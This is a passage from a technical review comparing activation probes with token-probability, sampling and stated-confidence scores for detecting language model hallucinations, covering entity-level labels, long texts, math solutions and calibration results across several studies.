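Armstrong and colleagues also compared the directions found on ARC-Challenge, TruthfulQA and the biology questions in MMLU, a large set of exam questions. In three of the five models, the directions were nearly at right angles, with cosine similarities below 0.17 in absolute value (0 is a right angle, 1 the same direction). The highest value in any model was 0.31. The researchers inferred that models represent different kinds of correctness separately, and that this explains why probes transfer poorly. In the three smaller models, the ARC direction raised accuracy on TruthfulQA by 5 to 13 points, while a direction from TruthfulQA itself raised it by 38 to 45. On HellaSwag, which asks for the most natural ending to a passage, the ARC direction lowered accuracy by 11 to 27 points.

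The angles don't explain these results very well, though. In Qwen-2.5-1.5B, the ARC and biology directions were also nearly at right angles, yet the ARC direction improved accuracy on the biology questions by 20 points. The biology direction itself brought no improvement. The researchers suspect that the small number of biology examples, some of them borderline, made that direction noisy, and a noisy direction will be nearly at right angles to almost any other. The transfer results are consistent with Orgad and colleagues' finding that signals of correctness are partly specific to a skill, but the angles add little evidence for it.

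### Why the results disagree

Much of the disagreement between studies arises because they compare probes with output scores of different strengths. Probes beat the probability of the question, the average probability of a whole statement and cloze scoring by wide margins, but these scores all omit or dilute the output's information about the answer. Against a stronger score, the lowest token probability in the exact answer, Orgad and colleagues' probes ranged from 0.01 behind to 0.11 ahead on TriviaQA.

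The reported advantage of probes also depends on which token positions they use and how many labeled answers they are trained on. With thousands of labeled answers and access to the exact answer tokens, probes matched or beat every output score on TriviaQA except one, which was ahead by 0.01. With 400 labeled answers and only the first few positions, they did worse than simple confidence. Fifty examples were enough to find a useful direction in Armstrong and colleagues' experiments, but the model was given answers in a fixed format, with the right and wrong answers to the same question side by side. Generated answers are harder for a probe because each question usually comes with only one answer, so the probe has to separate that answer's correctness from everything else about the question.

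The advantage of probes also depends on the model. Orgad and colleagues found that probes had no advantage on TriviaQA for either base model but led by 0.10 and 0.04 for the two instruct models, whose token probabilities predicted correctness less well. Carmichael argues more generally that the signal left in activations after accounting for confidence depends on a model's architecture and training. If so, results from GPT-2 and Pythia may not carry over to newer models.

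The remaining leads may exaggerate how much activations add, because Mahaut, Orgad, Roy and their colleagues did not compare their probes with a baseline fitted to output scores. Orgad and colleagues computed more than a dozen output scores for each answer, and combining them might have reduced the probes' lead, particularly on factual questions, where it never exceeded 0.10.

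## Direct comparisons on long texts and worked solutions

A short factual answer usually contains one fact, so one score is enough. A biography may contain a hundred names, dates and places, and most of them may be right even when several are invented, so calling the whole text "right" or "wrong" would be misleading. Averaging over tokens can also hide a doubtful fact. If a model gives one token in a 500-token biography a probability of 0.01 instead of 0.9, perhaps because it is guessing a birth year, the perplexity of the whole text rises by less than 1%. Resampling the whole text and comparing the samples doesn't help much either, because two accurate biographies of the same person will still mention different things.

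Researchers therefore label and score smaller pieces of text. *Can Your Uncertainty Scores Detect Hallucinated Entity?* (Yeh, Kamachee and colleagues, 2025; later published as *HalluEntity*) separately labels each entity, meaning a short phrase such as a date or place. In its example, "He was born on March 9, 1941, in Ramos Mejia", the date is right and the place is wrong. Other researchers use claims, short statements such as "He was born in Ramos Mejia" that a second model extracts from the text. Worked solutions in mathematics contain few names or dates, so the natural unit is the step, which *ConfSpec* (2026) defines as the text up to the next blank line.

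Entities have exact boundaries, so a detector can flag one as soon as the model writes it, whereas extracting a claim means waiting for the end of the sentence. But many errors misstate how real things are related. For example, "elected to the National Academy of Sciences in 1946" can be false although the academy is real. Obeso and colleagues let their labels cover a longer phrase in such cases. Their labeled phrases had a median length of five tokens, and about a tenth were longer than 13.

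### Token probabilities on single entities

Yeh and colleagues tested how well token probabilities can be used to detect false entities. They divided 157 biographies written by GPT-3.5 into 18,785 entities, of which 15% were false. They then ran the biographies through 17 open models and computed uncertainty scores from the probability each model gave to each token.

With Llama 3 8B as the reader, negative log-probability and entropy, each averaged over the tokens of an entity, both had an AUROC of 0.57. Claim-conditioned probability did no better. It measures how much of the probability of the likeliest alternatives to each token belongs to those that contradict the text. Focus did best, with an AUROC of 0.78. It counts only names, numbers and other keywords, corrects for how common each word is, and adds some of the uncertainty about earlier words to the scores of later ones. Larger readers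 usually improved the results by less than 0.01.

Yeh and colleagues explain the poor results with a sentence that lists an actress's films. After "appearing in films such as", any of several titles could correctly come next, so each gets a low probability and the entropy is high, even though the model may have no doubt about any of the films. Word position also hurt the results, because the reader models were least confident at the start of a sentence, but only 9% of the first six words were false, compared with 36% of the last six.

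Two features of the test made token probabilities look worse than they might in practice. GPT-3.5 wrote the biographies, but the scores came from 17 other models, so they measure how unlikely the text was under a different model. GPT-3.5's own probabilities might have done better. The entities also include ordinary words such as "he" and "on", which are rarely false. Some of Focus's advantage may come from ignoring these words, since about a third of nouns were false, compared with 12% of prepositions. Yeh and colleagues recommend trying the model's internal states instead, but they did not test a probe.

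### Probes on single entities

Obeso and colleagues tested probes on text that the probed model had written. They used LongFact, a set of 2,280 requests for factual information, and a new set about ten times as large, with requests for biographies, scientific references and accounts of court cases. In the web-search labeling described earlier, Claude could also mark an entity as impossible to verify. The researchers counted these entities as hallucinations too, so a true but obscure fact was labeled a hallucination if the search failed to confirm it.

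Missed errors and false flags in the labels affect the test differently. Claude correctly labeled every planted error that it marked as an entity, but it never marked the other 19.4%. The long-text test scores only marked entities, so it leaves out errors like these. Claude also wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unaltered entities. Wrongly flagged entities stay in the test, where a detector loses points for recognizing that they are true.

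#### Training with the span maximum

Obeso and colleagues built the rule that an entity's score is the highest probability p among its tokens into the training as well. With y = 1 for a hallucinated entity or token and y = 0 for the rest, the loss they minimized was

$$\mathcal{L} = (1-\omega)\sum_{i} w_i\,\mathrm{BCE}(y_i, p_i) + \omega \sum_{s} \mathrm{BCE}\!\left(y_s, \max_{i \in s} p_i\right)$$

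where i runs over tokens and s over entities, and BCE is the binary cross-entropy, −log p if y is 1 and −log(1 − p) if y is 0. The weight w is 10 for tokens inside an entity and 1 for the rest, because most tokens lie outside any entity.

Suppose the probe assigns the three tokens of a date probabilities of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9. If the date is false, the second term is −log 0.9, or 0.11, which is small despite the low scores on the first two tokens. If the date is true, the term is −log 0.1, or 2.30, because one high score is enough for a false alarm. During training, ω rises from 0 to 1, so the probe learns from every token at first and later concentrates on the one that reveals the error.

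For the main results, the researchers trained the probes on about 25,000 texts and answers from five models. They also trained a stronger version with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which adds small trainable matrices to the layers below the probe.

#### Uncertainty scores for long text

The researchers applied the same maximum rule to perplexity and token entropy as to the probe. To adapt semantic entropy, they cut the text off just before each entity and had the model write ten short continuations. GPT-4.1 grouped the continuations, and the semantic entropy calculated from these groups was the entity's score.

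A text with 50 entities therefore needs 500 continuations, while the probe needs none. *Simple Factuality Probes* (2025), which covers models of up to 405 billion parameters, reports that probes use up to 100 times fewer arithmetic operations than sampling. The adapted score also has the original score's problem with lists. If the text stops after "appearing in films such as" and the ten continuations name ten different real films, semantic entropy reaches its maximum of 2.30 nats even though none of the continuations is wrong.

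#### Results

The table gives AUROCs for two Llama models. HealthBench contains medical questions with long answers, and MATH contains mathematics problems. Neither was in the probes' training data.

| Test | Model | Perplexity | Token entropy | Semantic entropy | Linear probe | LoRA probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact | 8B | 0.760 | 0.742 | 0.719 | 0.854 | 0.894 |
| LongFact | 70B | 0.706 | 0.712 | 0.714 | 0.867 | 0.905 |
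| HealthBench | 8B | 0.651 | 0.665 | 0.654 | 0.856 | 0.896 |
| HealthBench | 70B | 0.645 | 0.647 | 0.604 | 0.873 | 0.906 |
| TriviaQA | 8B | 0.902 | 0.938 | 0.910 | 0.918 | 0.965 |
| TriviaQA | 70B | 0.812 | 0.842 | 0.810 | 0.948 | 0.983 |
| MATH | 8B | 0.714 | 0.782 | 0.852 | 0.845 | 0.885 |
| MATH | 70B | 0.780 | 0.689 | 0.793 | 0.864 | 0.875 |

On the long texts, the linear probe beat the best uncertainty score by 0.09 to 0.23. The lead was largest on HealthBench, where the uncertainty scores did worse than on LongFact but the probe did just as well. HealthBench's medical questions were a new subject for the probe, but the answer length and labeling method were the same as in training.

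The linear probe also caught more hallucinated entities than the uncertainty scores did when each method's threshold was set to wrongly flag 10% of the supported ones. In the 70B model's LongFact answers, the probe caught 65% of the hallucinated entities, compared with 39% for semantic entropy and 30% for token entropy. In a text with 80 supported entities and 20 hallucinated ones, the probe would catch about 13 of the hallucinated entities and wrongly flag 8 of the supported ones. Obeso and colleagues consider this too unreliable for high-stakes use.

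Some of the probe's lead may come from learning how Claude labels text. Suppose a quarter of the entities are false, and Claude also flags 15.8% of the true ones at random. A detector that classified every entity correctly would then have an AUROC of only about 0.84, and the probes scored higher. Perhaps Claude made fewer mistakes on these texts, or more of the entities were false. But the probe may also have learned a pattern in Claude's mistakes. For example, Claude may often have failed to verify obscure facts, and the probe may have given such facts high scores. Perplexity and entropy were not trained on the labels, so they could not learn such a pattern. Relabeling 224 texts with a stronger Claude model changed the AUROCs by only about 0.01, but a second Claude model using the same search procedure may well make the same mistakes.

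A fitted output baseline might have narrowed the gap, especially if it could also learn that dates are more likely to contain errors than prepositions, and the ends of sentences more likely than the beginnings.

The result was different on TriviaQA, where plain token entropy beat the linear probe by 0.02 AUROC on the 8B model, probably a real difference given 2,000 test questions. On the 70B model, the probe led by 0.11. The researchers kept only questions that the model answered correctly in all five attempts or in none, which is probably the main reason these AUROCs are so much higher than those from the earlier TriviaQA studies. With this selection, a probe can also do well just by recognizing which questions are too hard for the model.

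### What the LoRA probe changes

The LoRA probe had the best AUROC in every row of the table, but it is weaker evidence than a linear probe about what the original model's activations contain. Unlike linear probe training, LoRA training changes the model's computation to make its hidden states more useful for detecting hallucinations, so the probe may rely on information that was not easy to read in the original model.

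It can also change the model's answers. With the light regularization used for the table's figures, the altered 8B model won only 34% of comparisons with the original on a set of general requests judged by GPT-4.1, where 50% would mean equal quality. Its accuracy on the MMLU exam questions fell from 70.9% to 67.4%. A stronger penalty for departing from the original model's output probabilities raised these figures to 53% and 71.2%, and kept most of the gain in AUROC on LongFact, which was 0.890 compared with the linear probe's 0.854.

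Obeso and colleagues also tried using this kind of probe to stop the model mid-answer. On SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions, the model declined to answer whenever any token scored above 0.5. Per 100 questions, this reduced the 70B model's wrong answers from about 55 to about 9, and its right answers from about 21 to about 10. They did not try a threshold on token entropy for this purpose, so the experiment doesn't show whether a probe is needed.

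### Asking the model about its own sentences

A simpler approach is to show the model a sentence it wrote and ask whether the sentence contains a hallucination. Obeso and colleagues found that this worked fairly well for TriviaQA answers, with AUROCs of 0.81 to 0.89, but poorly for sentences in long texts, with AUROCs of 0.58 to 0.68. The 70B model did better than the 8B model.

They then used LoRA to train the models on labeled sentences to answer "Yes" or "No" correctly, which helped only slightly. This is surprising, because a model computes the probability of "Yes" from its last hidden state, much as a linear probe does. A trained model could use the information a probe reads from its activations to answer. The small gain may come from the prompt or the training method, and Obeso and colleagues acknowledge that other versions might work better.

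### Transfer between long and short answers

Labeling trivia answers takes much less work than checking every name in a long text, so a probe trained on trivia would be useful if it also worked on long texts. Obeso and colleagues tested this with linear probes on the 8B model. Probes trained only on TriviaQA had AUROCs about 0.10 lower on LongFact than probes trained on long texts, and adding more trivia questions didn't close the gap. The loss was smaller in the other direction, with probes trained only on long texts coming within 0.05 of TriviaQA-trained probes on TriviaQA.

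A loss of 0.10 is about the size of the linear probe's lead on LongFact with the 8B model. A probe trained on trivia would score around 0.75 there, compared with 0.76 for perplexity. For this model, the probe's advantage over output scores on long text therefore seems to depend on training on labeled long texts.

Probes can also do worse when they are trained on a different kind of error from the kind they have to detect. In 2024, CH-Wang, Van Durme and colleagues trained probes to find unsupported phrases in text based on a given source (*Do Androids Know They're Only Dreaming of Electric Sheep?*). The probes were reliable on the task they were trained for but transferred poorly to other tasks. Probes trained on errors that people had edited into a text also did poorly on errors that a model had made itself. This is a reason to train on a model's own mistakes, as Obeso and colleagues did.

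### Probes on text from other models

Obeso and colleagues also trained a LoRA probe on each of five models, using only that model's own texts, and tested each probe on texts from the other four. They ran each finished text through the probe's model to compute its hidden states. The AUROCs were typically only 0.02 to 0.04 lower than on the model's own texts.

When Llama processes a text by Gemma, Llama's activations can reflect Gemma's uncertainty only where it shows in the words. The probe must therefore be using information about how Llama processes the text, such as whether it recognizes the fact, or about the text itself, such as how obscure the topic is. Since the probe does almost as well on another model's text as on Llama's own, most of its accuracy doesn't seem to depend on uncertainty in the writing model that doesn't show in the text.

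The knowledge of the model reading the text probably explains some of this. Probes on larger models did better on texts from every model, and all the probes did worse on texts from larger models, which may include true facts that a smaller reading model hasn't learned. But larger models also had larger LoRA matrices, so the reading models differed in more than knowledge. The models may also share many gaps in their knowledge, in which case the reading model's uncertainty would be a good predictor of the writing model's. The researchers did not report the same test for linear probes.

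Because of this transfer, a company could check text from a commercial model whose activations it can't see by running the text through an open model with a probe. This requires an extra pass.

### Scoring claims with attention weights

Shelmanov, Fadeeva and colleagues (2025), in *A Head to Predict and a Head to Question*, trained a larger detector, called an "uncertainty head", without changing the language model. The head is a small transformer with about 10 million parameters. For each token, it takes in the probabilities of the most likely next tokens and the model's attention weights on the few preceding tokens, which measure how strongly the model draws on each one. It averages its results over the tokens of a claim and outputs the probability that the claim is false.

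They trained the head on biographies generated by Mistral 7B Instruct, using GPT-4o to extract and label the claims. They tested it on biographies and seven other topics, including films, inventions and landmarks. For comparison, they trained SAPLMA, Azaria and Mitchell's hidden-state classifier, on the same training biographies. The figures below are AUPRCs.

| Detector | Biographies | Average of seven other topics |
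|---|---|---|
| Chance | 0.29 | 0.15 |
| Perplexity | 0.36 | 0.19 |
| Mean token entropy | 0.42 | 0.24 |
| Claim-conditioned probability | 0.50 | 0.28 |
| SAPLMA (hidden states) | 0.54 | 0.35 |
| Uncertainty head | 0.66 | 0.44 |

The hidden-state classifier easily beat perplexity and entropy, but it was only 0.04 ahead of claim-conditioned probability on biographies, even though it was trained on biographies. It was slightly behind claim-conditioned probability on inventions. Averaging over all the tokens of a claim, instead of taking the maximum, may have lowered its scores. In a further test with Gemma 2 9B, detectors trained on English biographies were tested on Chinese ones. SAPLMA scored 0.33, compared with 0.44 for token entropy and 0.54 for the uncertainty head.

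Shelmanov and colleagues also varied the head's inputs. On held-out biographies, the head scored 0.642 with attention weights and token probabilities, 0.582 with hidden states alone, and 0.589 with all three. Overfitting is the likely cause of the drop from 0.642 to 0.589, since adding hidden states doesn't remove any information, and the heads that used them did begin to overfit after one to three passes through the training data. Hidden states hold a lot of information about a text's subject, which a flexible classifier can memorize.

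The head's success shows that a trained detector can do much better than untrained scores on claims, but not how much of the gain comes from the model's internals. The comparison of inputs doesn't include a transformer trained on token probabilities alone, which might achieve part of the same gain by learning which uncertain tokens matter.

### Worked solutions

A math problem usually has one final answer, so resampling works well again. For MATH, Obeso and colleagues sampled ten solutions to each problem and computed semantic entropy over the final answers. On the 8B model, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.852, against 0.845 for the linear probe. That gap is smaller than the standard error, which is about 0.017 for a test of 500 problems, so the two methods effectively tied. On the 70B model, the probe led by 0.07.

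The tie is a good result for the probe in one respect, because it was trained on trivia answers and on names and dates in long texts, not on mathematics. But its score for a solution was the highest value at any token, and longer solutions have more chances to produce a high value. Longer solutions are also wrong more often, so the probe could have gained accuracy from length alone. The token entropy score was also the highest value at any token and would have had the same benefit, yet it did worse on both models.

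The test did not check whether either method could find the mistake in a solution. Semantic entropy over final answers can't locate it because it ignores the steps. A probe scores each token, but the labels in this test covered only the final answer, so it is unclear whether the highest score falls where the reasoning goes wrong. Steps are also harder to label than dates, since a step can follow correctly from an earlier wrong one.

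*Uncertainty-Aware Step-wise Verification with Generative Reward Models* (2025) uses a second model to judge each step of a mathematical solution, and a score called CoT Entropy to estimate how sure the judge is of its verdict. CoT Entropy did better than the other uncertainty scores tested in this role, but it measures the judge's uncertainty, not that of the model that wrote the solution. An uncertainty head could be applied to steps instead of claims, because it only needs to know which tokens to score. However, Shelmanov and colleagues tested theirs only on factual claims, and a head trained to detect factual errors may miss mathematical ones, such as a dropped minus sign.

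## Stated confidence, sampling agreement and probes on the same questions

Most of the studies so far compared probes with scores computed from token probabilities. Stated confidence and sampling agreement need only the text of the answers. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, compared both methods with a probe on the same questions. They pre-registered their hypotheses and pass rules, committing to them before seeing the results.

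### The design of the audit

Ghosh and colleagues tested five Qwen2.5 models: the instruct versions with 0.5, 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, and the base version of the 7-billion model. Three question sets tested recall: the most popular fifth of PopQA, the least popular fifth, and SimpleQA. Three tested reasoning: GSM8K (school arithmetic problems) and the easier and harder levels of MATH. Each of the 30 combinations of model and question set, called cells, had 500 questions, with 300 for training, 100 for calibration and 100 for testing.

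The researchers measured sampling agreement on ten answers to each question. The probe was a logistic regression on the hidden state at the last prompt token. They trained it to predict whether a question was "inconsistent", meaning that the semantic entropy of its ten answers was above the median for its cell, not whether the answer was correct. The probe therefore resembles the semantic entropy probe of Kossen and colleagues, and the audit gives little evidence about how a probe trained on correctness would have performed.

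Each part of the study had to pass a check. A human had to agree with at least 95% of 200 automatic grades, and agreed with 97.5%. Confidence scores obtained by asking in different ways had to have Spearman rank correlations of at least 0.60, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. A probe had to reach an AUROC of 0.65 at some layer and beat both probes trained on shuffled labels and a classifier that used only the question's words. Its AUROC also had to stay between 0.40 and 0.60 on the token embedding, the model's input before the first layer, which contains no information about the question at that position. A higher score there would suggest a leak or noise.

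### Three ways of asking for confidence

Ghosh and colleagues asked for confidence as a number from 0 to 100, as one of five labels from "certain" to "no idea", and as a choice between answering and passing. In the last format a right answer earned one point, a wrong answer lost two, and a pass scored zero.

The three formats put the questions in very different orders, which suggests they don't measure the same thing. The rank correlation was +0.126 between numbers and labels, −0.069 between numbers and the choice to answer, and +0.247 between labels and the choice to answer, all far below the required 0.60.

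The models' decisions to answer or pass were inconsistent with their stated confidence. Under the scoring rule, a model that is right with probability p scores an average of p − 2(1 − p), or 3p − 2, points by answering, so it should answer whenever p is above two-thirds. The models stated a confidence of 90 or more in 13,121 of 15,000 responses. If that confidence were accurate, answering would score at least 0.7 points on average, but the models passed on 26.8% of those questions.

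The correlation is low partly because of the formats. Numbers bunched near 100 are hard to rank, and a choice between two options can't reproduce a fine ordering. But if the measures shared a signal, neither problem would make their correlation slightly negative.

Larger models may state their confidence more consistently, at least when only the wording of the request changes. *Look It Up* (2025) asked GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet for a confidence between 0 and 1 on 100 queries, and found correlations of 0.84 to 0.88 between two phrasings of the request. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) also found stated confidence fairly robust to rewording, though less so in models of 32 billion parameters or fewer, especially when they had to choose among verbal labels. Ghosh and colleagues tested only small models and changed the type of response as well as the wording, so their result doesn't establish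 a general property of stated confidence.

### Calibration without information

The Brier score (mean squared error) can hide the reason why one score does better than another. Sorting the answers into bins by stated probability splits it into three parts:

$$\mathrm{Brier} \approx \underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_k n_k (f_k-o_k)^2}_{\text{reliability}} \;-\; \underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_k n_k (o_k-\bar{o})^2}_{\text{resolution}} \;+\; \underbrace{\bar{o}(1-\bar{o})}_{\text{uncertainty}}$$

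Bin k holds n_k of the N answers, f_k is the average stated probability in the bin, o_k is the share of the bin's answers that are right, and ō is the share right overall. Reliability measures calibration error, so lower is better. Resolution measures how much accuracy differs between bins, so higher is better. Uncertainty depends only on the questions and the model's accuracy.

Suppose a model gets 30 of 100 questions right. A forecaster who states 30% every time has a reliability error of 0 and a resolution of 0, so the Brier score equals the uncertainty, 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. Another forecaster states 70% for 40 questions, of which 24 are right, and 20% for the other 60, of which 6 are right. These forecasts are 10 points too high in both groups, which gives a reliability error of 0.01. But accuracy is 60% in one group and 10% in the other, which gives a resolution of 0.06 and a Brier score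 of 0.01 − 0.06 + 0.21 = 0.16. The first forecaster has the better expected calibration error (ECE), 0 against 0.10, even though its forecasts don't help anyone decide which answers to check.

The audit found a similar result. All three signals were available for 842 test questions from ten of the 30 cells, and the models answered 28% of these questions correctly. The last row of the table shows the score for a constant forecast of 28%.

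| Signal | ECE | Reliability error | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence (five labels) | 0.037 | 0.002 | 0.032 | 0.171 |
| Probe | 0.050 | 0.002 | 0.052 | 0.152 |
| Sampling agreement | 0.070 | 0.008 | 0.064 | 0.147 |
| Always 28% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.202 |

Stated confidence had the best ECE but the worst Brier score, while sampling agreement had the worst ECE but the best Brier score. Sampling agreement had twice the resolution of stated confidence but used about ten times as much compute. Its Brier score was only 0.006 better than the probe's, a difference that may be due to chance. One would expect a small gap if the probe had learned to predict the disagreement among samples without seeing them.

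Stated confidence was well calibrated even though the same models often gave confidences of 90% or more. The table uses the label format, and Ghosh and colleagues rescaled the signals within each cell, which pulls a signal that predicts little towards the cell's average accuracy. In nine of the ten cells, rescaled stated confidence never rose above 50%.

This rescaling probably also inflates the resolution of stated confidence. The cells differ in accuracy, so even a signal that only repeated each cell's average accuracy would have some resolution once the cells were pooled. Rescaling raised the pooled correlation between stated confidence and the probe from 0.086 to 0.83, and Ghosh and colleagues attribute most of the rise to differences in difficulty between cells. Within a single set of questions, the other two signals may therefore outperform stated confidence by more than the table shows.

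A much smaller comparison gives a less clear ranking. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) tested GPT-4.1-mini on 50 graduate-level science questions. Sampling agreement had the highest rank correlation with correctness, 0.31, compared with 0.21 for stated confidence and 0.19 for P(True). Stated confidence was better for choosing which questions to leave unanswered, but none of these differences is reliable with only 50 questions.

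### A bag of words and the early layers

Ghosh and colleagues also trained probes at 21 evenly spaced depths in the network to find how early a probe can work. They recorded the first depth at which the AUROC was at least 0.65 both there and at the next depth. On average, this was 7% of the way through the network for recall and 28% for reasoning. This could mean that a model detects an unfamiliar fact almost as soon as it starts processing the question.

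The word classifier's results suggest a simpler explanation, which is that the probe at this early layer picks up what kind of fact a question asks for. The classifier uses TF-IDF, a "bag-of-words" method that counts the words in a question, gives rarer words more weight and ignores word order. The early probe did not beat it in nine of the 11 recall cells. With the 7B instruct model on the least popular PopQA questions, for example, the probe had an AUROC of 0.697 and the classifier 0.788. PopQA builds its questions from templates, so a few words are enough to tell whether a question asks for a capital city or a film's producer, and some kinds of fact are much harder than others.

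Probes on deeper layers predicted correctness better than the word classifier did. In the recall cells, the best probe's AUROC was 0.04 to 0.13 higher, but that probe was picked from 21 depths using about 100 questions, so the true leads are probably smaller. The word classifier was much less useful on GSM8K, where its AUROCs were 0.50 to 0.63, compared with 0.68 to 0.75 for the best probes. Arithmetic problems use similar everyday words whatever their difficulty.

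The difference in depth itself rests on shaky evidence. The pre-registered test used only five depths and passed, with a gap of 13.6 percentage points, but an exact permutation test gave p = 0.052. The test with 21 depths gave a gap of 21.3 points and p = 0.004, but Ghosh and colleagues designed it after seeing the first result. Without GSM8K the gap falls to 12.6 points. The other hypotheses fared worse:

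| Pre-registered hypothesis | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Different ways of asking for confidence agree | Failed |
| Sampling agreement is best calibrated, then the probe, then stated confidence | Failed: pooled ECEs were 0.036 to 0.043, with no significant difference |
| Features of the question explain when stated confidence disagrees with the other signals | Not supported: the pattern did not repeat across cells |
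| Base and instruct models differ in how their signals line up | Untested: the base model used essentially two of the five labels |
| Probes work at shallower depths for recall than for reasoning, and in larger models | Partly supported: size made no clear difference |

### How a model produces a stated confidence

The weak link between stated confidence and the probe leaves it unclear where the stated number comes from. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) traced its origin, mainly in Gemma 3 27B. The prompt contained a trivia question, the model's answer and, after a line break, a request to rate the answer. The model might work out its confidence only when it reaches the request, or it might do so by the end of the answer.

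The experiments suggest that the model stores an assessment of its answer at the line break after the answer and retrieves it later to produce a rating. The researchers took the hidden state at the line break after an answer the model rated low and inserted it at the same place in a prompt the model would have rated high. The stated confidence fell, although the question and answer stayed the same. The same swap at the next token had no such effect. In a second experiment, they blocked attention to particular tokens while the model produced its rating. Blocking the question and answer changed about 10% of the ratings, no more than a control did, while blocking the line break changed about 21%. These effects were partial, so the rating may also depend on information that reaches it in other ways.

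Linear probes on the activations at the line break could predict both whether the answer was right and what confidence the model would state. Six measures based on token probabilities explained only 10% of the variation in stated confidence, compared with 38% for the activations, so stated confidence reflects more than token probabilities. But it was no better at detecting errors, with an AUROC of 0.71 compared with 0.75 for the average log-probability of the answer.

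*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) suggests that stated confidence reflects a model's willingness to stand by its answer more than whether the answer is correct. Four models answered multiple-choice questions and rated their confidence. Later they saw their answer again and chose whether to give it to a user or say "I don't know". Confidence stated as a label had an AUROC of 0.53 to 0.65 for correctness, and its AUROC for the later choice was higher in every case, by 0.05 to 0.26. The probabilities the models gave the option letters had AUROCs of 0.62 to 0.80 for correctness. After Kumaran removed what stated confidence shared with those probabilities, the remainder still predicted the model's choice but was close to chance at predicting correctness.

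On this account, stated confidence mostly reflects how readily the model commits to its answer. That fits poorly with the audit, where stated confidence had almost no relation to whether the model answered or passed. The audit used much smaller models, nearly all their stated confidence values were close to the maximum, and the choice to answer or pass carried explicit penalties. Any of these could explain the difference.

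Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, used linear probes on Qwen2.5-7B. One probe explained 55% of the variation in how often the model answered a question correctly, and another explained 85% of the variation in its stated confidence. The two probe directions were nearly perpendicular, with a cosine similarity below 0.04. Miao and Ungar conclude that the model encodes an accurate estimate of its correctness that its stated confidence doesn't reflect. The angle is weak evidence for this, because noise alone can produce it and probes with perpendicular weights can still give correlated scores when the activations are correlated.

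Probes on a model's activations don't always predict correctness better than its output confidence does. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), probes were applied to Gemma 3 27B's activations just before it answered a multiple-choice question. They explained 39% of the variation in its stated confidence and 58% of the variation in its calibrated output confidence, but predicted correctness with an AUROC of only 0.59, compared with 0.62 for the output confidence itself.

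### Recalibration

Some of a probe's lead over stated confidence can come from a difference in scale that a simple correction would remove. In *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested two reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before answering. A linear probe trained on about 10,000 TriviaQA answers read the hidden state between the reasoning and the answer. It beat stated confidence on ECE, AUROC and Brier score for both models on all four sets of factual questions.

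For Qwen3-14B on TriviaQA, the Brier scores were 0.184 for stated confidence and 0.081 for the probe. About half of this gap came from reliability error (0.052 for stated confidence and 0.001 for the probe), and the other half came from resolution (0.059 and 0.116). Xi and colleagues then recalibrated stated confidence with isotonic regression, which fits a rising step curve from stated confidence to observed accuracy. This removed the probe's calibration advantage by cutting the ECE of stated confidence from 0.178 to 0.013, slightly below the probe's 0.015. The AUROC stayed at 0.825, as it would with any rising curve, compared with 0.948 for the probe.

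The correction was fitted to TriviaQA and did not carry over to the other three datasets, where the corrected numbers had an average ECE of 0.274, compared with about 0.06 for the probe. The model answered 73% of the TriviaQA questions correctly but only 26% of the others, and the fitted curve could not adjust for that drop.

The probe's high AUROC came mainly from separating questions the model could answer from those it couldn't. For separating correct from incorrect answers to the same question, its AUROC was only 0.65. Choosing the highest-scoring of 32 answers gave 77.8% accuracy on TriviaQA, compared with 77.1% for a majority vote.

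*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) applied the same correction, Platt scaling, to probes and output scores. Platt scaling fits an S-shaped curve with two parameters to each score. The paper studies when to rely on a model's judgement and when on a human's, which requires estimating how likely the model is to be right. The table gives the results for Qwen3.5-9B before and after scaling. Computed confidence is another score derived from the model's outputs.

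| Score | ECE before | ECE after | Brier before | Brier after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 0.141 | 0.072 | 0.198 | 0.184 |
| Neural-network probe | 0.125 | 0.039 | 0.202 | 0.196 |
| Sampling agreement | 0.130 | 0.037 | 0.222 | 0.197 |
| Entropy of sampled answers | 0.629 | 0.025 | 0.663 | 0.189 |
| Stated confidence | 0.221 | 0.020 | 0.235 | 0.198 |
| Computed confidence | 0.250 | 0.016 | 0.255 | 0.187 |

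Before scaling, a probe had the best ECE and a probe had the best Brier score. After scaling, all four output scores had a lower ECE than either probe, while the linear probe still had the best Brier score, by 0.003. Entropy improved the most because it isn't a probability of being right, so its ECE and Brier score before scaling don't measure how useful it is.

The linear probe has the best Brier score despite its calibration error, so it must separate right from wrong answers better than the other methods. Its ECE of 0.072 implies a reliability error of at least 0.072², or about 0.005. Without that error, its Brier score would be around 0.179, only 0.008 better than computed confidence. When Shi and colleagues used learned confidence scores, including the linear probe's, to choose between the model's answer and a human's, no method consistently beat using the better of the two alone across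 datasets.

A low ECE after scaling can also be misleading if it comes from pooled data. For the commercial models in the same study, scaling on pooled training data reduced the overall ECE to between 0.04 and 0.09, but the ECE within individual datasets stayed at 0.14 to 0.18. The overall ECE was lower because errors in opposite directions on different datasets partly cancelled out.

### When stated confidence is a weak opponent

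Beating stated confidence shows little when a model gives nearly the same number every time. Cacioli (2026), in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, found that Gemma 3 4B stated near-maximum confidence for 97.7% of its TriviaQA answers, which gave an AUROC of 0.554. The main probe reached 0.805, a lead of 0.25. But the entropy of the model's first answer token reached 0.701, so most of that lead disappears with a better choice of output score. (Cacioli also reports 0.999 for self-consistency, but that score counts how many of ten samples are correct, so it requires the answer key.)

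Stated confidence can still be useful when a model mostly repeats a few values. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, found that three numbers made up 78% to 92% of the responses from each of six larger models. Averaged over three datasets, the AUROC was 0.88 for GPT-5.2 and 0.74 to 0.84 for the others. A scale from 0 to 20 worked better than the usual 0 to 100 for every model. A probe that beats a small model's stated confidence may therefore not beat a larger model's, or confidence that is asked for in a better way.

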